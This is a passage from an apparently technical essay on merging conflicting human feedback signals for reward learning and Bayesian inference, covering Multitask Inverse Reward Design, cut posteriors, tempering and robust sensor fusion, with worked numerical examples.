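Their own method grew out of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The designer has usually tested the function in a few training environments, so it probably leads to good behaviour there but may fail elsewhere. In the 2017 paper's model, the probability that the designer writes a particular reward function rises exponentially with the true return of the behaviour it produces in training.

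Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) also uses the behaviour that each input produces. It generates one reward function for the distribution in three steps.

- Draw a mixing proportion b between 0 and 1.
- Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from a noisily rational agent that pursues the words' reward with probability b and the choices' reward otherwise.
- Infer the one reward function that best explains the whole set, using the maximum causal entropy model.

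Repeating these steps with new values of b produces the distribution. In the experiments, b came from a distribution weighted towards the extremes, with 41% of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Suppose Alice's words imply x = 2 and her choices imply x = −2, with β = 1. The simulated agents then choose toast 88% of the time when x = 2 and 12% of the time when x = −2. If b is 0.7 and the set is large, 65% of the simulated meals are toast, and the method infers x = 0.63. At b = 0.9 it infers 1.42, and at b = 0.1 it infers −1.42. In half of the repetitions, the inferred x is above 1.2 or below −1.2. Only 12% of the repetitions give a value between −0.28 and 0.28, the range where the product of likelihoods put 95% of its probability. Because the inferred values vary so widely, a robot using this distribution has good reason to ask before cooking.

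MIRD doesn't use the confidence or the amount of data behind each input. Ten thousand recorded meals and one passing remark would have equal influence unless the designer changed the distribution of b by hand. This prevents a confident but wrong source from dominating the learned reward, but when the human models are good, it gives up the main advantage of multiplying likelihoods.

### What Theorem 2 protects against

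The inferred reward function reproduces the average features of the simulated trajectories, provided that the agent acts on it with the same level of noise. This is a known property of the maximum causal entropy model. Since the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the true return is then a weighted average of what the two inputs would have earned:

true return = α × (return from the words' reward) + (1 − α) × (return from the choices' reward)

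Here α is between 0 and 1. It follows directly that the lowest true return from any reward function in the distribution equals the lower of the two inputs' returns (Theorem 2). The result can't be worse than both inputs, so combining them doesn't amplify error when error is measured as regret.

Adding rewards has no such guarantee. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give a case with three possible outcomes, A, B and C, whose features are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9, 0). One input reward counts only the first feature, which makes A the best outcome, and the other counts only the second, which makes B the best. Their sum is highest for C, which lacks the third feature that A and B share. If the person cares only about that third feature, optimizing either input alone scores 1 and optimizing the sum scores 0. MIRD imitates mixtures of A and B, so it keeps the shared feature and scores 1.

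The same equation also limits how well MIRD can do, because its true return can't exceed that of the better input. If the person values the first two features equally and the third not at all, C is worth 1.8, but MIRD still gets only 1. The delivery robot shows the same limit. (This calculation and the next one are also illustrations.) With near-perfect simulated agents, every mixture has an average regret of 0.6, the same as either channel alone. That is better than the 1.2 from multiplying the likelihoods, but adding the two sets of weights gave no regret. The constraint that makes MIRD safe also prevents one source from making up for the other's mistakes.

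The guarantee has some further gaps.

- It applies to average returns. At b = 0.5 the robot's inferred weights are both zero, so it crosses the lawn and chimes at random, and on a quarter of deliveries it does both.
- It requires the robot to keep acting noisily. Suppose a fourth route crosses nine tenths of the lawn and chimes for nine tenths of the usual time, in place of the route that does both in full. When b is close to 0.5, the inferred weights are slightly positive, and a robot that plans perfectly takes this route, with a regret of 1.08. This happens in only about 3% of draws, but then the result is worse than both inputs.
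- It holds only in the environment where the simulation took place. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one kitchen may produce different behaviour in another.

The theorem also does not prevent harmful fusion. If Alice's words are right, some of the reward functions in the distribution are almost as bad as the one inferred from her choices. A system that tossed a coin and followed one input would have the same worst case, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike the coin toss, MIRD gives a planner a distribution it can use to decide when to stop and ask. That distribution does not protect against an error that both inputs share, because every reward function in it keeps whatever the inputs agree on.

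### Seven methods in a cooking gridworld

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD against other methods in a small kitchen with the flour, dough, cake, toast and pasta described above. The robot used a version of attainable utility preservation, a planning rule that discourages actions which close off other goals. At each step it chose the action with the highest value of

expected return − λ × (average loss of attainable return, compared with doing nothing)

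The average runs over the combined distribution of reward functions, and λ sets how cautious the robot is. Because the penalty applies to single actions rather than whole plans, the robot can start a plan and stop just before a step that would destroy something that might later prove valuable.

Five of the methods work directly with the reward weights: the sum of the inputs, a bell curve around the inputs' average, all weighted averages of the inputs, all feature-by-feature mixtures with equal probability, and all weighted averages of those mixtures. The other two are MIRD and MIRD-IF, a variant that simulates behaviour from the feature-by-feature mixtures as well as from the inputs.

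The table covers three situations. In the first, one input favours cake and the other favours toast, and pasta is a mild second choice for both. In the second, both inputs favour cake. In the third, one input gives 1 point for toast and the other gives between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. The robot should then make dough and wait.

| Method | Cake or toast, pasta second | Both favour cake | Strong toast, weak cake |
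|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Made cake or toast | Made cake | Always made toast |
| Bell curve | Kept the flour | Failed to make cake | Equally reliable at every imbalance |
| Averages of inputs | Made dough | Made cake | Less reliable than MIRD |
| Feature mixtures | Kept the flour | Made cake | Less reliable than MIRD |
| Averages of mixtures | Kept the flour | Made cake | Less reliable than averages of inputs |
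| MIRD | Made dough | Made cake | Most reliable |
| MIRD-IF | Kept the flour | Made cake | Slightly less reliable than MIRD |

In the first situation, the conflict over the jar of flour, summing the reward functions was the only method that led the robot to turn the flour into dough and then into a finished dish. The sum is a single reward function, so the robot had no other goal to protect by keeping the flour or stopping at dough.

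In the second situation, one input was the state of the kitchen, which already contained a cake. A learning method inferred that someone had wanted it and gave cake a weight of about 0.1. The other input gave cake a weight of 1. The bell curve had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that the person dislikes cake, so the robot held back. A method can therefore fail by being too uncertain, even when both sources agree that the person likes something.

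In the third situation, comparing behaviours helped because a simulated agent makes toast whether toast is worth 1 point or 100, so the size of a reward affects MIRD much less than it affects methods that average the weights. But the robot using MIRD sometimes did nothing instead of making dough. If all the simulated trajectories in a set happened to make toast, the inferred reward function could give dough a negative weight, which penalised the robot for a step that both dishes need.

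These demonstrations clearly show how the methods differ, but they give little evidence about which would work best in practice. Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed each situation to show a particular desideratum, chose most of the rewards by hand, and checked the outcomes over five random seeds. They didn't test whether the distributions lead to good questions, which is the main reason to include intermediate trade-offs.

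### Mixing the inputs feature by feature

MIRD-IF meets all four desiderata if only the weak form of informativeness is required. It loses the guarantee on behaviour, because a mixture need not behave like either input. For the delivery robot, the four mixtures of the lawn and chime weights are (0.4, −0.6), (−0.6, 0.4), (−0.6, −0.6) and (0.4, 0.4). They include the true weights, which MIRD's inputs miss, but also the worst pair, under which the robot crosses the lawn and chimes. This is an improvement if the robot can ask one question about lawns and one about chimes, since the answers can identify the true weights. If it instead picks a reward function from the distribution and acts on it, its regret may double.

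The number of mixtures also grows quickly with the number of features on which the inputs disagree, reaching about a million at 20 features. The mixtures aren't always balanced. In the kitchen with strong toast and weak cake, two of the four mixtures favour toast, one favours cake and one favours neither. This imbalance explains why MIRD-IF was less reliable than MIRD there.

Both versions require a list of all possible states, known dynamics and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Each reward function in the distribution needs its own round of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn could take too much computation to be practical with neural networks.

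### Asking a person to settle the conflict

Later work addresses the problem more than it uses the algorithm. Kaufmann and colleagues connect the problem with disagreement among people who label data for chatbots. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) describe their research as closer to MIRD than to the original inverse reward design, but they drop MIRD's formal assumptions and combine reward functions learned by neural networks. They learn a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then add these together with weights based on one person's comparisons of trajectories.

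In a simulated emergency, a robot had to rescue six people and spend time fighting a fire. One reward came from demonstrations of rescuing and the other was written by hand. After 25 comparisons, the robot saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. With a reward model trained only on 1,000 comparisons, it saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps on the fire. The second method had neither the demonstrations nor the handwritten reward, so the test wasn't quite even.

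Peschl and colleagues also tested whether a combined reward preserves behaviour common to its sources. One simulated expert helped people and another cleaned tiles, and both avoided breaking vases. A hostile user then preferred whichever trajectory broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because no positive weighting of the two rewards favours breaking them. Peschl and colleagues note that this protection holds only if each reward leads to safe behaviour by itself. It is also narrower than MIRD's, since a weighted sum can lose a behaviour that both rewards lead to but neither directly rewards, as it did with outcomes A, B and C.

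All the feedback in these tests came from programs. When 10% of the answers were random, the robot's behaviour moved sharply away from the intended balance of goals. Peschl and colleagues also warn that combining several forms of supervision risks accumulating the errors and modelling assumptions of each.

Asking Alice has a more basic problem, which is that her answer about toast and cake is another statement and will probably be distorted by whatever distorted the first one. If she praised the toast to impress her friends, she may well do so again, and the system would count the repeated error as confirmation. A better test would remove the suspected cause, for example by asking her in private or by letting her order tomorrow's lunch today, when the cake isn't in front of her.

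## A small sound sample combined with a large biased one

Alice's words and choices were equally credible. In other cases a designer has good reason to trust one source more, but that source is much smaller. Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009), in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*, warn that Bayes' theorem can give a suspect source too much influence over a sound one. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, use an example from that work in which an unknown quantity θ has a true value of 0. A sound source gives 100 observations of θ, each with a noise of 1. A second source gives 1,000 observations with the same noise, but all are shifted upwards by 1.

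### Three estimates from the same data

Suppose the averages are exactly 0 and 1 (in Jacob and colleagues' simulated data they were 0.06 and 1.04). The average of n such observations has variance 1/n, and the standard way to combine two averages is to weight each by one over its variance.

The sound source alone gives 0, with a standard error of √(1/100) = 0.10.

An analyst who ignores the shift gives every observation the same weight:

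θ = (100 × 0 + 1,000 × 1) ÷ 1,100 = 0.91, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √1,100 = 0.03

A more careful analyst suspects a shift and gives it a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second average then has a variance of 0.1² + 1/1,000 = 0.011 as an estimate of θ, so its weight falls from 1,000 to 1 ÷ 0.011 = 91:

θ = (100 × 0 + 91 × 1) ÷ 191 = 0.48, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √191 = 0.07

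The truth is 30 standard errors from the first combined estimate and almost 7 from the second. The second analysis fails because the real shift is ten times the assumed standard deviation. That standard deviation, 0.1, equals the standard error of θ from the sound data, so the calculation splits the gap between the sources evenly, attributing 0.48 to θ, 0.48 to the shift and the rest to noise. More data from the second source would not help, because the assumed shift alone contributes a variance of 0.01, and the estimate would settle at 0.50. If the analyst had assumed a standard deviation of 1, the estimate would have been 0.01 ± 0.10, and the 1,000 observations would have contributed almost nothing.

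Jacob and colleagues also measured how well each analysis predicts the sound data, by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. The total log-probability was −144.5 when they started from a vague prior and −165 when they started from what the second source implied about θ. The sound data are therefore about 800 million times less probable under the second analysis.

### A few careful comparisons and many cheap ratings

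An audio guide has to learn whether visitors like jokes in its commentary. (The example and its calculations are illustrative, not published results.) On average, visitors are indifferent to the jokes, so a joke adds 0 points, and the time it takes subtracts 0.3. Some visitors hear two versions of a commentary and say in private which they prefer. Many more tap a star rating on a screen that shows a laughing face after each joke, and the face raises their impression by 1 point.

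A choice between two versions carries less information than a measurement with a noise of 1. With β = 1 and two equally good versions, each comparison adds p(1 − p) = 0.25 to the information about θ, so 400 comparisons are equivalent to the 100 sound observations. Under Baur and colleagues' formula for ratings, a star rating adds at most a third, so at least 3,000 ratings are needed to match the 1,000 biased observations. The estimated cutpoints can't correct for the shift, because the shift affects only commentaries with jokes.

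With comparisons alone, the guide leaves the jokes out. With either combined estimate, it tells them, at a regret of 0.3 per joke. This is harmful fusion but not error amplification, because the estimated value of a joke from the ratings alone would have been 1.

### Cutting feedback

A cut posterior uses the sound source alone to estimate θ, then uses that estimate to interpret the suspect source. Write b for the shift. Ordinary Bayesian inference gives

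P(θ, b | both sources) = P(θ | both sources) × P(b | θ, suspect source)

and the cut posterior changes only the first factor:

P_cut(θ, b) = P(θ | sound source) × P(b | θ, suspect source)

*Cuts in Bayesian graphical models* (Plummer, 2015) quotes a software manual that compares the cut to a valve that lets information flow in only one direction. With the cut, the guide's estimate of a joke's value stays at 0 ± 0.10. Even with the overconfident assumption about b, the cut posterior gives a shift of 0.91 ± 0.10, close to the true 1, whereas the full posterior gives 0.48. The advantage of a cut over discarding the ratings is that if the same laughing face appears after anecdotes, the guide can subtract the estimated shift from the anecdotes' ratings.

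Plummer's example uses surveys of a cancer-causing virus in 13 countries and counts of cervical cancer in the same populations. Because the formula linking infection rates to cancer is speculative, the cancer counts in a joint analysis distort the estimated infection rates, which the surveys measured directly. The joint analysis and the cut gave estimates of the link that barely overlapped.

A cut also requires more computation. Plummer showed that the standard algorithm for cuts doesn't converge to a well-defined answer. Three sampling methods gave three different results for the same model. One alternative is to run a separate analysis for each of many plausible values of θ. The other is to move between those values in small steps, and this small example needed about 64 to 128 of them.

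The main drawback is lower precision, because the analyst gives up whatever the suspect source could have added about θ. Autenrieth, Karchev and colleagues (2026) accept this loss in astronomy, in *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels*. Astronomers use one type of exploding star to measure distances, but surveys confirm the type of only about 1% of the explosions they record, and the other types are hard to model. The method repeatedly draws a type for each explosion from a classifier's probabilities, analyses only those labelled as the useful type, and averages the results. It recovers the true values if the model of that type is right and the classifier's probabilities are suitably calibrated.

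### How much bias pooling can tolerate

Pooling n₁ sound and n₂ shifted observations as if there were no shift reduces the expected squared error, compared with the sound ones alone, only if

shift² < 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

The limit for the guide is 0.105, about one standard error of the sound sample. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error for other shifts. The last column uses a weight calculated from the data, as explained below.

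| True shift | Sound source alone | Shift ignored | Shift assumed to be about 0.1 | Data-driven weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The limit shrinks as the samples grow. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for randomised trials combined with observational data. For estimates of how a treatment's effect varies between people, simple pooling started to do worse than the paper's own method at a bias somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75 standard deviations when the sample was 300. With a sample of 3,000, this happened between 0.25 and 0.5 standard deviations.

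### Intermediate versions

A designer can also choose a point between a full cut and full fusion. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, introduce an influence parameter η that runs from 0 (the cut) to 1 (ordinary Bayesian inference). The method first estimates θ with the suspect source's likelihood raised to the power η. It then estimates that source's own parameters given θ, with the likelihood at full strength. Carmona and Nicholls choose the η that best predicts new data, and estimate that the whole procedure takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary analysis.

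They tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 25 sound observations and 50 less noisy ones shifted by 1. The best η lay strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of the datasets. In a study of ancient farming, the odds that larger settlements used less manure were 5.5 to 1 under the cut and 117 to 1 at the chosen η of 0.82.

Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. When the misspecification is too mild for standard tests to detect reliably, the cut has less bias and the full posterior has less variance. They mix the two, giving the full posterior the weight

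ω = (variance under the cut − variance under full fusion) ÷ (difference between the two estimates)²

with a maximum of 1. In the guide's case, with the shift ignored, ω is 0.0091 ÷ 0.91² = 0.011, and the estimate is 0.01. The result is the same as if the analyst had estimated the typical size of the shift from the gap between the sources instead of assuming 0.1.

Frazier and Nott prove that, under general conditions, their mixture is more accurate than the cut. In a test with 100 sound and 1,000 contaminated observations, full fusion was more accurate than the cut when contamination was light and less accurate when it was heavy, while the mixture was more accurate than the cut throughout. That test covered only small shifts. In the table, the data-driven weight does slightly worse than the sound source alone when the shift is 0.2. That shift is only about two standard errors, so in some samples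 the gap looks like noise and the ratings get too much weight. The method became more accurate as Frazier and Nott added unknowns, which is encouraging for rewards with many features.

*Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) summarises existing theory as showing that partial cuts are optimal when the misspecification is mild. A full cut is safer when the bias is plainly large, as it is in the guide's ratings.

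### Tempering

Tempering means raising a likelihood to a power λ between 0 and 1 before multiplying:

P(θ | both sources) ∝ prior × P(sound source | θ) × P(suspect source | θ)^λ

*Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) derives the effect of the power λ for simple models, where n observations count as λn. If the shift is ignored, λ = 0.1 makes the guide's 1,000 biased observations count as 100, and the estimate is 0.50. With λ = 0.01 they count as 10, and the estimate is 0.09. The expected squared error is lowest when λ is about 0.001, which makes all 1,000 count as one. With a shift of 0.1, the best λ would be about 0.09.

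Tempering is easy to add to almost any method, and it is safer than deliberately assuming too low a β, because it leaves each channel's own estimate unchanged and only widens its uncertainty. But the power is hard to choose. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that in the basic method the analyst has to fix it in advance, and that a wrong choice risks bias and false positives. A fixed power also doesn't protect against a large enough biased sample. With λ = 0.01 and 100,000 biased observations, the guide's estimate would be back at 0.91. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) likewise warns that in some versions of the method, a large source can dominate even when it conflicts with the target data.

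Newer methods set the power from the data. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes several, including one that treats the power as another unknown. It also describes an alternative to tempering that gives each source its own value of θ and estimates how close the values are, so the outside source automatically has less influence when the sources conflict.

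Using one power per channel also weakens a channel's accurate evidence when the channel is wrong about only one feature. If the delivery robot's designer tempers the demonstrations with λ = 0.1, the combined weights move from (0.3, 0.3) to about (−0.13, 0.39). The robot stays off the lawn but still chimes, because the ratings now have even more influence over the chime. Tempering both channels equally would leave the weights at (0.3, 0.3).

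### Catastrophic fusion in speech recognition

Engineers met the same problem, harmful fusion, in the 1990s when they combined microphones with cameras that read lips. Movellan and Mineiro (1998), in *Robust Sensor Fusion*, call it catastrophic fusion, which means that a combined system performs worse than one of its parts would alone.

They trace the cause to assumptions about noise. Their basic recogniser measures the squared distance between a signal and the typical signal for each word. Suppose, for illustration, that the typical video signals for two words are at 0 and 1, with a noise of 1. A signal at 2 favours the second word by a margin of 2² − 1² = 3. If something blocks the camera and the signal jumps to 10, the margin grows to 10² − 9² = 19, so the video influences the result more even though its signal now resembles neither word.

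Their remedy is to estimate each channel's noise level together with the word, so the recogniser compares the logarithms of the squared distances. The margin is then log(4 ÷ 1) = 1.39 for the signal at 2 but only log(100 ÷ 81) = 0.21 for the signal at 10, so a badly corrupted channel loses influence.

Movellan and Mineiro tested both rules on recordings of 12 students saying the digits one to four, so guessing would get 25% right. They trained the system on clean recordings of 11 students and tested it on recordings of the twelfth, with traffic and radio noise added to the sound and a grey patch covering part of the picture.

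| Input | Standard fusion | Estimated noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sound alone | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Clean sound, clean video | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Clean sound, 40% of the picture covered | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Clean sound, picture fully covered | 61.5% | 93.8% |

Adding useless video to perfect sound made standard fusion 34 percentage points worse. The remedy recovered nearly all of this loss but made results about one point worse when both signals were clean. In all 49 combinations of sound and video quality, standard fusion did at least as well as the worse channel alone, so it did not amplify errors. The system already tempered the video's likelihood by multiplying its log-likelihood by a fixed 0.18, the best weight in earlier tests, but this did not prevent the failure.

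The remedy works because a covered picture fits every word badly, which signals a problem. A consistent bias gives no such signal, since the guide's ratings fit a joke value of 1 well. If the guide ignored the shift and estimated a noise level for each source, its estimate would move from 0.91 to 0.95. The larger, biased sample would determine the estimate, and the calculation would treat the sound comparisons as the noisy source.

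### Relatives of these methods in reward learning

Baur, Metz, Krasheninnikov and their respective colleagues did not include a cut posterior in their fusion experiments, so the results don't show whether one would help with human feedback. Some reward-learning methods do resemble tempering. Horter and colleagues lower β for comparisons that a language model flags as possibly biased, and Metz and colleagues gave less weight to feedback types whose reward models were uncertain.

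A cut would be simple to build into a neural reward model like Baur and colleagues'. During training, the ratings would update the cutpoints and an explicit bias term but not the reward encoder. However, an unnecessary cut could do a lot of harm. In their cliff grid, trusting only the comparisons when all four channels were sound could have lost about 40 points.

### Knowing which source to trust

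All these methods except Movellan and Mineiro's start from a source that someone has already decided to trust. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) explicitly assumes that the analyst has already identified which parts of the model are misspecified. Trusting the wrong source can cause a large error. Suppose visitors do value a joke at 1, and the comparisons are wrong because people don't like to admit it. The data would be the same, so the cut would still give 0 ± 0.10. Its error would be 1.0, compared with 0.09 for simple pooling.

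Predictive tests can't settle the matter either. Jacob and colleagues found that the sound source and the biased source, each used alone, best predicted their own data. Their procedure favours the cut because it assumes from the start that the first source defines θ. Carmona and Nicholls met the same problem with the cancer data, where the cut best predicted infections and full fusion best predicted cancers. The gap between the guide's sources is about seven times what the assumed shift and noise would normally produce, but, as with the gardener's feedback, it doesn't show which source is wrong.

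The objection is therefore correct, but a designer needs to know less to use a cut than to use the alternatives. Modelling the shift requires knowing roughly how large it is, and tempering requires knowing how much weight the ratings deserve. A cut requires knowing only that the comparisons are sound. It is easier to make a few hundred comparisons sound than thousands of ratings, because with so few a designer can make them private, randomise their order and check them. If there is no better reason to trust one source than the other, it is more honest to spread belief over both of the conflicting rewards than to cut either source.

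A designer may also have to trust different kinds of feedback for different features. The delivery robot's ratings are unbiased about lawns and its demonstrations are unbiased about chimes, so a designer who knew this could take the lawn weight from the ratings and the chime weight from the demonstrations. Both weights would then be right on average, but each would have a standard error of 1.0 and come out positive 27% of the time.

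The designer can also collect evidence about the sources. If the museum removed the laughing face from some of its screens, 100 observations' worth of ratings from those screens would average about 0 if the face caused the gap and about 1 if it had no effect, with a standard error of 0.1.
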